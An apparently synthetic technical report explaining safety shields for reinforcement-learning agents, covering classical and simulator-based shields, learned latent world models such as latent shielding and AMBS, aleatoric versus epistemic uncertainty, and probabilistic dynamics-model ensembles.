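# Shields built on model ensembles and learned world models, and whether their uncertainty can be trusted

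## What is a shield, and what changes when its model of the world is learned?

A shield is a component that checks each action a reinforcement-learning agent proposes and, if the predicted risk is too high, replaces it with an action from a backup policy. Control engineers call a similar device a safety filter. The earliest shields used an environment model that engineers wrote by hand, and some later ones ran a copy of the environment's own simulator. The shields in this report instead estimate danger with a model learned from data, which can be badly wrong about situations the data do not cover.

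In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly receives an observation from its environment, picks an action and collects a numerical reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that maps observations to actions, to increase the total reward. Learning also requires exploration, which Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) describe in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* as trying new actions to gather information. Exploration is hazardous on a physical machine because nobody yet knows what a new action will do.

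The usual mathematical description is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function and a transition function. The transition function gives the probability of each next state, which depends only on the current state and action. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent receives an observation that may not identify the state. In Atari games, a standard example, the console's full state is 128 bytes of memory plus some registers and timers, while the agent sees only a screen image of 210 by 160 pixels (Giacobbe and Kroening, 2021, *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*). Agents in such settings often need to remember earlier observations.

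### The classical shield

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought shields into reinforcement learning from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems. Building a shield this way requires a safety specification and an abstraction of the environment. The specification is written in temporal logic, a language for statements about sequences of events, such as "the tank never overflows". The abstraction is a coarse finite model that keeps only what matters for safety. It must be conservative, which means it allows for everything the real environment might do.

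Their running example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to 1 litre per second flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each setting for at least three seconds. An algorithm uses these facts to build a safety game between two players. The environment player picks any observation the abstraction allows, the system player picks an action, and the system player loses if the game reaches an unsafe state. The tank's game has 602 states. Solving it yields the winning region, which is the set of states from which the system player can stay safe forever whatever the environment does.

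The shield then permits an action only if every possible result lies inside the winning region. In the tank, it forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. Opening the valve commits the system to three seconds of inflow, which could add 6 litres if nobody draws water. From 93 litres, that would raise the level to 99, as close to the limit as the specification allows. All of this computation happens before the agent's first step. At run time, the shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from (preemptive shielding) or wait for the agent's choice and override it if it is unsafe (post-posed shielding).

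Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shielded agent never violates the specification, during training or afterwards, and that the shield blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the abstraction could turn it into a violation. Both proofs assume a correct abstraction. If the real environment does something the abstraction rules out, the system player wins the game and the shield has no further obligation. For example, the proofs don't cover a tank that leaks 3 litres per second if the abstraction rules out such a leak. They call the need for a model the method's main downside, and argue that it is unavoidable wherever the safe actions depend on the state, since something has to determine which actions are safe.

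A classical shield also treats every possible accident alike, however improbable. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) points out that it may therefore block most actions in an environment with any randomness. A common relaxation, the δ-shield, blocks an action only if it raises the probability of eventual harm too far above the lowest achievable from that state. This allows more actions but doesn't guarantee a limit on the total risk, because an agent can take several individually acceptable risks in a row.

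They also prove that no shield can keep the overall probability of harm below a set limit without interfering with some policies that already meet it. Suppose a coin toss sends the agent down one of two branches, each with one harmless action and one fatal action, and the limit is 0.5. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one branch meets the limit, but a policy that takes it in both always dies. The shield has information only about the branch the agent is in, so it must either interfere with the first policy or allow the second. This problem arises even with a perfect model, and learned shields have it too because they also evaluate actions one at a time.

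### Looking ahead with the real simulator

Nobody has a usable abstraction of Atari games, because their rules are machine code inside an emulator. Giacobbe and Kroening therefore used the emulator itself. They wrote 43 safety properties for about 30 games, ranging from "do not lose a life" to game-specific rules such as not letting the gun overheat in *Assault*, and tested agents trained with the strongest available algorithms. Every agent violated 24 of the 43 properties, including the overheating rule, which only requires the agent to stop firing for a moment.

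Before each action, their remedy, bounded prescience shielding, runs the emulator forward from the current state for up to $H$ steps and checks whether the action can be continued along a path with no unsafe state. The shield forbids actions that have no such path, and the agent takes its most preferred remaining action. If no action qualifies, the agent's original choice goes ahead. A property is "shallow" if an agent can always avoid violating it by acting differently within the last 10 frames before the violation. With $H = 5$ and no retraining, two agents came to satisfy all the shallow properties in all 30 test runs.

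The look-ahead is exact, but it is short and can require a lot of computation. With $n$ actions there are up to $n^H$ paths to check, so the 18 Atari actions give almost 1.9 million paths at $H = 5$, and each extra step multiplies that by 18. In practice the shield usually checks far fewer, because it tries the agent's own plan first and searches for alternatives only when that plan fails. The short horizon is a more serious limit. In *Bowling*, the throw that misses every pin happens hundreds of frames before the miss. One of the two agents violated 26 of the 43 properties in every run, with or without the shield.

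A delivery robot in an office building has neither a conservative finite model of its corridors, doors and pedestrians nor a way to try an action, see the result and undo it. He, León and Belardinelli (2021), in *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?*, add that hand-written models of complex environments pick up inaccuracies and human biases, and that a simulator used during development may be too slow or unavailable when the agent is running.

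### Bounded safety

Shields with a finite look-ahead need a correspondingly finite notion of safety. Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, state it in a logic for probabilistic systems, starting from a formula that describes a single safe state. For a car it might be

$$\Psi = \neg\text{collision} \land (\text{red-light} \Rightarrow \text{stop}),$$

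which holds in a state where the car is not in a collision and, if the light is red, has stopped. A sequence of states satisfies bounded safety, written $\square^{\leq n}\Psi$, if $\Psi$ holds in the current state and in each of the next $n$ states.

Traffic is partly random, so the same starting state can lead to many sequences. Δ-bounded safety requires bounded safety with probability at least $1-\Delta$:

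$$s \models \mathbb{P}_{\geq 1-\Delta}(\square^{\leq n}\Psi).$$

Goodall and Belardinelli used $n = 30$ and $\Delta = 0.1$ in their experiments. With these values, a state $s$ passes if the probability of going 30 steps without colliding or running a red light is at least 90%. A smaller $\Delta$ makes the shield stricter and leaves less room for exploration.

The probability is computed for a fixed policy, so the same junction can pass for a careful driver and fail for a reckless one. Bounded prescience shielding checks a weaker condition, that some safe continuation exists.

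Passing the test does not make a whole journey safe, for two reasons. First, the test ignores anything that happens after step $n$. Goodall and Belardinelli give the example of a robot that detects a vat of acid two squares away but cannot detect that a nearby conveyor belt leads into another one. Second, $\Delta$ limits the risk in each window of $n$ steps, not the total risk. If ten successive windows each carried an independent 10% risk, the chance of at least one violation would be about 65%.

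### Labels in place of a model

A shield without a given model can check Δ-bounded safety by learning a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, and using it to estimate the probability. Latent shielding, which He and colleagues introduced, samples futures from a model that works on a compressed internal representation of the observations. Other shields train an ensemble of models and treat disagreement between them as a sign of danger. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stays closer to classical shielding by estimating an explicit MDP from the agent's experience and rebuilding the shield as new data arrive. For that shield to improve, the agent has to explore beyond what it currently allows, so safety and exploration conflict.

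Such approximate shields still need a little outside information. He et al. assume only a function that labels each state the agent visits as safe or unsafe. For many tasks, that is far easier to supply than a model. For example, a bumper sensor can detect a collision without a model of what causes collisions.

A shield that relies on a learned model loses the strict guarantees of classical shielding. It can satisfy bounded safety, at least approximately, with respect to its model, but He and colleagues state that safety in the real environment then depends on how faithfully the model captures that environment. Goodall and Belardinelli likewise offer probabilistic bounds instead of strict guarantees. Unless the model has been trained in advance, the agent must also enter some unsafe states during training before the shield can recognise them. In a small grid world with a fixed layout, bounded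 prescience shielding allowed no violations during training, while the learned shield of He and colleagues allowed an average of 1,262, compared with 2,306 with no shield. The learned shield therefore reduced violations but did not eliminate them, as a shield with a correct model or simulator can.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Whether a learned shield should be trusted in a given state depends partly on why its prediction is uncertain. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) stress the importance of separating aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness in the environment, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data or knowledge. More data could remove only the epistemic kind.

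Suppose a warehouse robot has driven through every corridor except one. In the familiar corridors, its wheels slip on about one trip in twenty. A thousand more trips would give a more precise estimate of that rate, but the robot still couldn't predict which trip will bring the next slip, so that uncertainty is aleatoric. In the unvisited corridor, the rate itself is unknown and could be 1% or 50%. This uncertainty is epistemic, and an afternoon of driving there would remove much of it.

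The line between the two is less fixed than the definitions suggest. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) points out that what counts as reducible depends on what one counts as knowledge. If the robot gains a sensor for floor moisture, slips that looked random may become predictable. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review that compares physicists' vocabulary with that of machine-learning researchers, reports that in machine learning, epistemic uncertainty usually means uncertainty about the model's parameters after training. Many parameter settings may fit the familiar corridors equally well but give different predictions for the unvisited one.

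Calibration means that stated uncertainty matches observed frequency. If the robot's shield is calibrated, about 10% of the occasions on which it predicts a 10% risk end in a violation. Calibration is a property of a collection of predictions, and it holds only for the kind of situation the collection came from. The shield can be perfectly calibrated in the familiar corridors and still be badly wrong in the unfamiliar one.

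Inputs unlike the model's training data are out-of-distribution (OOD). An unvisited place is not necessarily OOD in a way that matters. The model may well predict the last corridor correctly if it has the same floor, width and lighting as the rest, but there is no such reason to trust the prediction if the corridor contains a wet ramp.

### Sampling error, model error and label error

Suppose the robot proposes to enter the unvisited corridor. Its shield estimates the risk by sampling futures from a learned model and counting how many contain an unsafe state. This estimate can be wrong in three ways.

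Sampling error comes from estimating risk with a limited number of sampled futures. If the chance of a collision under the model is 10%, a batch of 20 independent samples will contain no collision about 12% of the time, and the action will appear to carry no risk. He et al. drew 20 samples per check in their grid world, and Goodall and Belardinelli drew 512 in Atari games. At a 10% risk, the typical error is about 7 percentage points with 20 samples and just over 1 with 512. With enough computing power, one can draw enough samples to make this error as small as needed.

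Drawing more samples does not reduce model error, the gap between the learned dynamics and the real ones. If the model assumes a dry floor where there is a wet ramp, ten thousand samples give a precise estimate of the risk on a dry floor, which may be far from the risk on the ramp. Small errors also build up over a long rollout, since each predicted state is the starting point for the next. Goodall and Belardinelli consider long rollouts impractical for this reason.

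Label error remains even if the predicted future is accurate, because the shield still has to identify which predicted states are unsafe. In a learned shield, a second network, the failure classifier, often does this. It can miss a real failure, such as one wheel hanging over the edge of a loading dock, or raise a false alarm. As an example of the harm false alarms can do, He and colleagues describe a classifier that starts out labelling every state unsafe, so the shield blocks exploration and the agent never collects the data that would correct the classifier.

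Labels written by people can be wrong too. Bounded prescience shielding searches real futures exhaustively, so it has no sampling or model error within its horizon, but Giacobbe and Kroening warn that the labels they derived from screen pixels were the most prone to mistakes. A classical shield has no sampling error, and has model error only where its abstraction wrongly rules something out. A learned shield can have sampling, model and label errors at once, and since it compares a single risk estimate with a threshold, one cannot tell from a bad estimate which error caused it.

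## How does a shield estimate risk by imagining futures in a latent world model?

A shield needs a model that can predict several steps ahead without new observations. The shield by He and colleagues uses the model from Dreamer, a family of reinforcement-learning agents by Danijar Hafner and colleagues. A Dreamer agent learns a latent world model, which compresses each observation into an internal state and predicts how that state evolves. The agent then trains its policy on trajectories the model predicts. Goodall and Belardinelli later used newer versions of Dreamer, so both of the shields that shaped this approach between 2021 and 2024 use the same architecture, the recurrent state-space model (RSSM).

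### The recurrent state-space model

An RSSM describes the situation at time $t$ with two vectors. The recurrent state $h_t$ is a deterministic summary of everything up to that point. The stochastic state $z_t$, which the model samples from a probability distribution, represents what the history doesn't determine. If a warehouse robot has just reached a half-open door, the recurrent state can record the door, while the stochastic state represents whether a forklift is about to come through it.

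Each time step begins with the recurrent model, a neural network that computes

$$h_t = f_\theta(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

from the previous latent state and the previous action $a_{t-1}$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. There are then two ways to obtain $z_t$. If the new observation $o_t$ has arrived, the representation model produces the posterior, $q_\theta(z_t \mid h_t, o_t)$. Without the observation, the transition model produces the prior, $p_\theta(\hat{z}_t \mid h_t)$, which is a forecast from the history alone. At the half-open door, the posterior can put nearly all its probability on "forklift" or "no forklift", because the camera image shows which is true. The prior has to divide its probability between them.

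Training brings the prior closer to the posterior. The agent stores sequences of real observations, so the training algorithm can compute both distributions at every step and reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, which measures how much they differ. Once the divergence is small, the model can predict the next latent state almost as well without the new camera image as with it, at least in situations like those in its training data.

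Several other networks, called prediction heads, take the pair $(h_t, z_t)$ as input. One reconstructs the observation, another predicts the reward, and in later versions of Dreamer a third predicts whether the episode ends. The model can predict the future without reconstructing the image, but reconstruction gives it a richer training signal and lets people see what a latent state represents.

An imagined rollout starts from the latent state of the current observation. The recurrent model applies the proposed action, the next stochastic state is sampled from the prior, and the policy chooses another action based on the result. This cycle then repeats. Predicting latent states involves far less data than predicting images. In the grid world of He and colleagues, the latent state had 230 numbers, compared with 12,288 in each camera image. Because the stochastic state is random, two rollouts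 from the same starting point can differ, with the forklift appearing in one and not in the other.

Dreamer trains its policy entirely on imagined rollouts, typically 15 steps long. A shield that uses the same world model therefore tests the policy in the model it was trained in, so an error in that model can affect both the policy's actions and the shield's risk estimates.

### Latent shielding

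He et al. added a violation classifier to the RSSM as an extra head that labels each latent state safe or unsafe. It learns from labels the environment supplies for the states the agent visits. In the training loss, a violation counts three times as much as a safe state.

Before the agent acts, the shield samples $N$ rollouts of $H$ steps. Each rollout starts with the proposed action and then follows the agent's policy, with a little random noise so that the sample also covers less likely choices. A rollout counts as unsafe if the classifier flags any of its states, and the shield rejects the action if the share of unsafe rollouts exceeds a threshold. It then tries the other actions and substitutes one for which it finds a safe trajectory. If it finds none, the agent takes a random action.

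In the grid world, the shield sampled 20 rollouts of only two steps each. He et al. lowered the threshold from 0.5 to 0.125 during training, so the number of unsafe rollouts needed to trigger an override fell from 11 to three. Sampling from the policy saves computation compared with bounded prescience shielding, on which they based this design, because the shield doesn't examine futures the agent is unlikely to choose. When the shield rejects an action, one can also reconstruct the imagined trajectories that led to the override.

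Training repeats three phases. The agent collects experience with the shield in place, the RSSM and its classifier learn from that experience, and the policy learns from imagined rollouts. Whenever a violation occurs or the shield overrides an action, a fixed negative reward replaces the environment's reward, so the policy learns to avoid actions that the shield would reject. He and colleagues left the shield off at the start of training so that the model could improve first.

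They tested the method in two environments and averaged each result over five training runs with different random seeds. In the grid world, the agent sees an image of the whole grid and moves towards randomly placed targets while avoiding red squares. On a fixed layout, the agent committed 0.30 violations per test episode with the shield and 2.25 without it. The shielded agent also collected more reward, 15,067 compared with 13,148. On procedurally generated layouts, the shield reduced test violations from 33.7 to 4.5 per episode.

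Training went much less well on the generated layouts. The shielded agents averaged 14,018 violations during training (standard deviation 1,852 across runs) and the unshielded agents 15,309 (standard deviation 4,686), a difference of about 8%. With that much variation, five runs are too few to show that the shield helped at all in this phase. The shield probably became useful only after the agent had made most of its mistakes, because the model first had to learn what danger looks like in many different grids. Bounded prescience shielding had no violations on these layouts either, in training or testing.

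In the second environment, a car must stop as close as possible to a cliff edge, but at each step its controls may stick and repeat the previous action. The shield looked six steps ahead. With a 10% chance of sticking, none of the three Dreamer agents fell in testing. The learned shield reduced training violations from 90 to 58, but the agent earned less reward than it did without a shield. With a 50% chance of sticking, the learned shield reduced violations from about 158 to 92. The simulator-based shield allowed 80, so even access to the real simulator did not prevent every fall.

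These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the overrides, because the shielded agent also received the negative reward for each override and violation. He and colleagues report no run with that penalty but without the shield, so some of the improvement at test time may come from a policy that learned to be more careful.

### AMBS: a cost head, a backup policy and two critics

Goodall and Belardinelli's approximate model-based shielding (AMBS) also samples futures from an RSSM, in this case DreamerV3's. It replaces the violation classifier, the search for another action and the short look-ahead.

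A cost head replaces the classifier. It is trained to predict 0 for a state that satisfies the safety formula and a fixed cost $C = 10$ for one that does not. Because the head predicts a number instead of a label, it can spread the cost of a likely violation over neighbouring steps. If the model cannot tell exactly when a car will hit a wall, the head might predict a cost of 4 at one step and 6 at the next.

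When the shield rejects an action, a learned backup policy supplies the replacement. This second policy also trains on imagined rollouts, but it minimises expected future cost and ignores reward. If engineers have a suitable backup, such as braking in a car, they can use it instead. The shield does not check the backup policy's action before the agent takes it, so an override helps only if that policy has learned something useful.

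The shield gets its longer look-ahead from safety critics, which are learned functions that estimate the future safety cost from a given state under a given policy. Here, the policy is the agent's ordinary, reward-seeking one, called the task policy. The shield rolls the model forward for 15 steps, then uses the critics to estimate the cost beyond that point. In the earlier example of a conveyor belt that leads into a vat of acid, the critics can learn to assign a high cost to the belt itself. A rollout that ends on the belt then counts as dangerous even though it stops before the vat.

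AMBS trains two critics and uses the lower estimate, because overestimated costs would make the shield too cautious. Another head makes the critics treat a violation as the end of the episode, so that costs after the first violation do not count and the estimates should stay below $C$. The cost of a rollout $\tau$ with $H = 15$ steps is

$$\text{cost}(\tau) = \sum_{t=1}^{H-1} \gamma^{t-1}\hat{c}_t + \min\{v_1^C(\hat{s}_H), v_2^C(\hat{s}_H)\},$$

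where $\hat{c}_t$ is the predicted cost at step $t$, $v_1^C$ and $v_2^C$ are the critics, $\hat{s}_H$ is the last latent state, and the discount factor $\gamma = 0.997$ makes later costs count slightly less. The rollout passes if its cost is below $\gamma^{T-1}C$, where $T = 30$ is the full look-ahead. This threshold is about 9.17, the discounted cost of a violation at step 30. An earlier violation costs more, so a lower total should mean 30 safe steps, provided the critics are accurate.

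The rule is much better at detecting near-certain violations after a rollout ends, as in the conveyor belt example, than moderate risks. A critic returns an average over possible continuations. If half the continuations from the last state soon end in a violation, the critics' estimate is about 5, well below 9.17, and the rollout passes. If all the rollouts ended in such states, the shield would count no violations, even though the chance of one between steps 15 and 30 might be close to 50%.

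The latent shield built by He and colleagues looked two or six steps ahead. Goodall and Belardinelli's AMBS paper gives the figure as 15, which was the length of the rollouts that He and colleagues used to train their policy. The increase to 30 steps in AMBS was therefore larger than the paper suggests.

### The acceptance rule in numbers

The shield samples $m$ rollouts and calculates the share that pass, $\tilde{\mu}$. It accepts the proposed action if

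$$\tilde{\mu} \geq 1 - \Delta + \epsilon,$$

where $\Delta$ is the tolerated probability of a violation and $\epsilon$ is an allowance for error in the estimate. If the estimate is within $\epsilon$ of the true probability, an accepted action satisfies Δ-bounded safety. Whether it is that close depends on the learned model as well as the number of samples.

In the Atari experiments, Goodall and Belardinelli set $\Delta = 0.1$, $\epsilon = 0.09$ and $m = 512$. The share of passing rollouts had to reach $1 - 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.99$, so at most 5 of the 512 could fail. Although the nominal tolerance was 10%, the shield allowed only about 1% of the sampled rollouts to fail. If each rollout independently had a 1% chance of failing, the shield would accept the action about 60% of the time. At 2%, it would accept the action only about 6% of the time.

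This strictness was deliberate. In an earlier version of the work, *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023), Goodall and Belardinelli considered subtracting the allowance instead of adding it. The shield would then accept any share of safe rollouts above 0.81, or up to 97 failures among 512. This would avoid rejecting actions that meet the 10% tolerance but let through some that don't. They chose the stricter rule and acknowledged that it could be overly conservative unless $\epsilon$ is very small.

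A strict 1% limit on imagined failures applies only to what the model predicts, so it gives little protection if the cost head misses a hazard or the critics average away a moderate risk.

### Results on Atari games

Goodall and Belardinelli tested AMBS on five games, using safety labels from the earlier work on bounded prescience shielding. In *Seaquest*, for example, a submarine must not run out of oxygen, get hit or surface without a rescued diver. Each agent trained for 10 million interactions, and the 30-step look-ahead covered about two seconds of play.

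The experiments compared AMBS with plain DreamerV3 and with a version of DreamerV3 that used a Lagrangian penalty. This penalty subtracts safety cost from reward and adjusts the weight of that cost during training. The comparison also included Rainbow and IQN, two strong agents that learn without a model of the environment. The table gives each agent's total violations during training.

| Game | DreamerV3 | DreamerV3 with AMBS | DreamerV3 with Lagrangian penalty | IQN | Rainbow |
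|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| *Assault* | 18,745 | 12,638 | 16,802 | 24,462 | 24,019 |
| *Double Dunk* | 877,499 | 66,248 | 359,018 | 188,363 | did not converge |
| *Enduro* | 167,933 | 132,147 | 174,217 | 129,012 | 108,000 |
| *Kung-Fu Master* | 427,476 | 10,936 | 567,559 | 284,909 | 612,762 |
| *Seaquest* | 73,641 | 40,147 | 64,679 | 53,516 | 67,101 |

AMBS had fewer violations than the other DreamerV3 agents in every game. It reduced violations relative to plain DreamerV3 by amounts ranging from 21% in *Enduro* to 97% in *Kung-Fu Master*. In *Enduro*, a racing game in which the agent must not crash, both model-free agents did better than AMBS. Goodall and Belardinelli were not sure why, but suggested that DreamerV3 might suit that game less well.

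With the shield, the best scores fell only slightly, if at all, and in some games they rose sharply. In *Seaquest*, the best score rose from 4,860 to 145,550. Goodall and Belardinelli think this happened because safety and reward largely coincide in these games, where an agent that stays alive can keep scoring.

Every figure comes from a single training run, so we cannot tell how much of any difference is due to chance. The largest reductions are unlikely to be luck, but the smaller ones could be. For an earlier version of the method, which used DreamerV2, Goodall and Belardinelli reported 11,726 violations in *Assault* without a shield and 8,579 with one. Even without a shield, the DreamerV2 agent had fewer violations than the shielded DreamerV3 agent in the later experiment, which used the same safety formula and number of frames. In *Seaquest*, the DreamerV2 shield reduced violations from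 15,697 to 4,889, but the best score fell from 11,400 to 7,040.

### Conflict between the policy and the shield

In *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2024) next tested AMBS in Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks in which the quickest route to the reward can lead through danger. Guided by camera images, a small vehicle must drive to a series of goals while staying out of hazardous areas. Its actions are continuous, unlike the fixed set of joystick moves in Atari.

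Unmodified AMBS produced highly variable returns. The proposed explanation is that the task policy and the shield competed for control. The task policy steers through a hazard because that is the shortest route, the shield makes the vehicle brake, and at the next step the task policy proposes the same route again. Neither policy drives around the hazard, and the task policy doesn't learn to stop proposing the blocked route because it trains only on reward.

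The remedy was to give the task policy some information about safety. Policy-gradient training makes an action more likely in proportion to the return that follows it, $G_t$. The simplest change, a penalty critic, replaces this return with

$$G_t - \alpha G_t^C,$$

where $G_t^C$ is the future safety cost and $\alpha$ sets its weight. The policy then learns to prefer routes that avoid the hazard, and the shield has less reason to interfere.

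Two other methods keep this penalty and also reduce the credit for unsafe behaviour. PLPG, adapted from the earlier probabilistic logic policy gradient, estimates how an action changes the probability of staying safe if the backup policy takes over afterwards. If the action sharply reduces that probability, its reward counts for little. COPT, short for counter-example guided policy optimisation, reduces the weight of rewards from imagined training rollouts that contain a violation, so that training does not reinforce high-reward but dangerous behaviour.

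Each result is an average over five seeds, and the violations below are given with 95% confidence intervals. The comparison agent, DreamerV3 with a Lagrangian penalty, already takes safety into account.

| Task | Violations: AMBS with penalty critic | Violations: Lagrangian penalty | Return: AMBS with penalty critic | Return: Lagrangian penalty |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PointGoal1 | 9,354 ± 3,734 | 24,996 ± 6,627 | 17.3 | 19.2 |
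| PointGoal2 | 29,720 ± 3,850 | 52,157 ± 6,151 | 10.6 | 15.8 |
| CarGoal1 | 11,423 ± 1,479 | 28,639 ± 4,644 | 8.9 | 11.2 |

PointGoal1 and PointGoal2 use a simple vehicle, and PointGoal2 adds vases that the vehicle must not hit. CarGoal1 uses a vehicle with two driven wheels that is harder to steer. On all three tasks, the confidence intervals for the violation counts do not overlap, which is stronger evidence than the Atari results. However, the shielded agents learned more slowly. On PointGoal2, their return was about a third lower after 1.5 million frames, and none of the methods appeared to have finished learning.

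The other penalty methods had somewhat more violations than the penalty critic in these runs, but they earned higher returns when Goodall and Belardinelli extended training on PointGoal1 to 10 million frames. The agent with the penalty critic became unstable and ended with a return of 16.6, while PLPG reached 19.5 and COPT 18.7, close to the Lagrangian agent's 19.7.

Goodall and Belardinelli call the penalties essential for AMBS to converge in Safety Gym, even though they also make the common argument for shields that safety does not depend on what the agent has learned. They report no run with the penalty critic alone, so the figures don't show how many violations the shield prevented and how many the policy trained with penalties avoided by itself.

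### One model and no measure of epistemic uncertainty

Latent shielding and AMBS each draw all their rollouts from a single model. Differences between the rollouts reflect the randomness that the model has learned, which is an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty but not of epistemic uncertainty. If no forklift ever came through the half-open door during training, the prior may give that event almost no probability. All 512 rollouts can then pass the safety check, just as they would at a safe door.

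AMBS has two critics that estimate the cost for the last state of a rollout, and it uses the lower estimate. If they estimate 2 and 9.5, AMBS uses 2, and the rollout passes unless the predicted costs before that state are high. This makes sense as a correction for critics that overestimate cost. But as in an ensemble, the disagreement could be a sign that the state is unfamiliar. Where the critics disagree through lack of data, taking the lower value makes the shield more permissive, when a measure of uncertainty would make it more cautious.

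A shield can also keep its model from getting the data it needs. He and colleagues gave the models of three agents the same starting image and the same ten actions, then decoded the predicted states into images. The model of the agent with latent shielding predicted the sequence best. They suggest, as one possible explanation, that the agent protected by the real simulator never entered unsafe squares, so its model had difficulty representing them. They inspected a few images and did not measure the difference, but the result fits the earlier point that a learned shield needs examples of unsafe states.

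None of the experiments compares the predicted risk with how often a violation followed, so the calibration of these shields remains unknown.

### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Later work divides a latent safety controller into an encoder, a latent dynamics model and a safety classifier, and the encoder no longer has to be trained with the agent. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) describes versions that use a frozen, pretrained encoder. The paper also notes that the whole approach assumes the latent state contains the information needed to recognise danger, and its experiments show that a controller can learn unsafe behaviour when this assumption fails. For example, a camera image of a sealed box does not reveal its weight, so a robot that relies on images alone may be unable to predict that lifting the box will tip it over, and more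 rollouts cannot supply the missing information.

*JEPA-Shield* (2026) judges safety from the robot's predicted physical motion instead of from the latent state. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns to predict compressed representations of future observations without reconstructing the images. The method trains a world model of this type, then freezes its encoder and dynamics. A small additional network translates imagined latent states into the robot's physical motion, and a second component locates unsafe areas from the current image features. The shield surrounds the predicted motion with a calibrated "tube", a margin for prediction error, and keeps a planned action only if a valid backup remains available afterwards. AMBS had no such margin and did not check its backup.

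Other successors changed the dynamics model itself. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) combines a shield with Gaussian processes, a statistical method that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. That uncertainty grows where data are scarce, and a single RSSM does not provide such a measure. Gaussian processes work poorly with high-dimensional inputs such as images, as Goodall and Belardinelli noted in 2023. *RECREG* (2026) applies recovery-based shielding to regular safety properties, which are rules about sequences of events that a finite-state machine can monitor. For example, a rule might forbid a robot from entering a room before it has sounded a warning.

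*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is about agents that adapt to a new task from experience in their context, without changing their weights. Its method computes two views of the same latent state, one for choosing actions and one for evaluating their safety. It learns a probabilistic transition model and an ensemble of cost critics in the safety view. The critics' estimates of an action's future cost can therefore differ, but a single transition model predicts the next latent state.

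## How does a shield use disagreement among an ensemble of models?

Latent shielding and AMBS each use a single model and have no warning when its predictions are poorly supported by data. An ensemble can provide that warning. Several models trained on the same prediction task with different starting weights or data samples should agree where data are plentiful and may disagree where data are scarce. A shield can therefore use ensemble spread, the difference between the members' predictions for the same input, to estimate epistemic uncertainty.

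Roboticists tried this early on for collision avoidance. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017) estimate the probability of a collision and the uncertainty of that estimate. They use networks trained on resampled data with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network. The robot moves cautiously until the uncertainty falls, so that its early collisions happen at low speed. They tested the method on a simulated and a real quadrotor and on a real radio-controlled car. Lütjens and colleagues (2018) also used estimates of model uncertainty, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates*.

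### Training a probabilistic ensemble

The usual design for ensembles of dynamics models comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018). Its method, probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling (PETS), plans actions that maximise expected reward. PETS is not a shield, but shields can use the same kind of model to estimate danger.

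Each member is a neural network that takes a state $s$ and an action $a$ and predicts a Gaussian distribution over the next state $s'$, with mean $\mu_\theta$ and variance $\sigma_\theta^2$. For a single state variable, training minimises the sum over all recorded transitions of

$$\frac{(\mu_\theta(s,a)-s')^2}{\sigma_\theta^2(s,a)} + \log \sigma_\theta^2(s,a).$$

This is the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, up to constants. The first term penalises errors, especially when the predicted variance is small, and the second penalises a large variance. If the squared error is typically 0.04, a predicted variance of 0.04 gives a loss of −2.22. The loss is worse if the variance is too small (−0.61 at 0.01) or too large (−1.58 at 0.16). A network can therefore learn how much randomness to expect in each situation without anyone labelling it.

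The members differ because each starts from its own random weights and trains on its own bootstrap sample, made up of $N$ draws with replacement from the $N$ recorded transitions. On average, a bootstrap sample omits about 37% of the transitions, so some members can miss a rare hazard entirely. If a warehouse robot has met a forklift at the half-open door only once, about two of five members will never train on that encounter. Chua and colleagues found five members sufficient in all their experiments.

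In a simple test, two probabilistic networks were fitted to 2,000 noisy points from a sine curve, with a wide gap in the middle of the data. The networks agreed near the data and tended to disagree in the gap.

The variance that a single network predicts cannot replace this disagreement, because the loss constrains that variance only at the training points. Chua and colleagues found that it occasionally fell to zero or grew enormously on unfamiliar inputs. They kept it between the lowest and highest values found on the training data, which prevents extreme values, but a variance within those limits can still be wrong.

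### Passing rollouts through the ensemble

PETS represents possible futures with particles, which are copies of the current state that evolve separately. The particles advance step by step like imagined rollouts, except that one of several ensemble members makes each prediction. Chua and colleagues used 20 particles. *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (2020) builds on PETS and uses the same process.

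They compared two ways of assigning members to particles. TS1 picks a random member for each particle at every step, while TS∞ keeps the same member for the whole rollout. TS∞ treats each member as one hypothesis about the world, which makes sense if the real dynamics do not change from step to step. It also lets the algorithm separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty over a long rollout. The aleatoric part is the variance among particles that share a member, averaged over members, and the epistemic part is the variance between the members' average particles.

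The choice of propagation method made little difference to reward in their experiments, but it could matter a lot to a shield. Suppose the robot spends 15 steps on a wet ramp, and one of five members predicts a crash at every step. Under TS∞, 20% of rollouts crash. Under TS1, each rollout has a one-in-five chance of using that member at each step, so about 96% crash.

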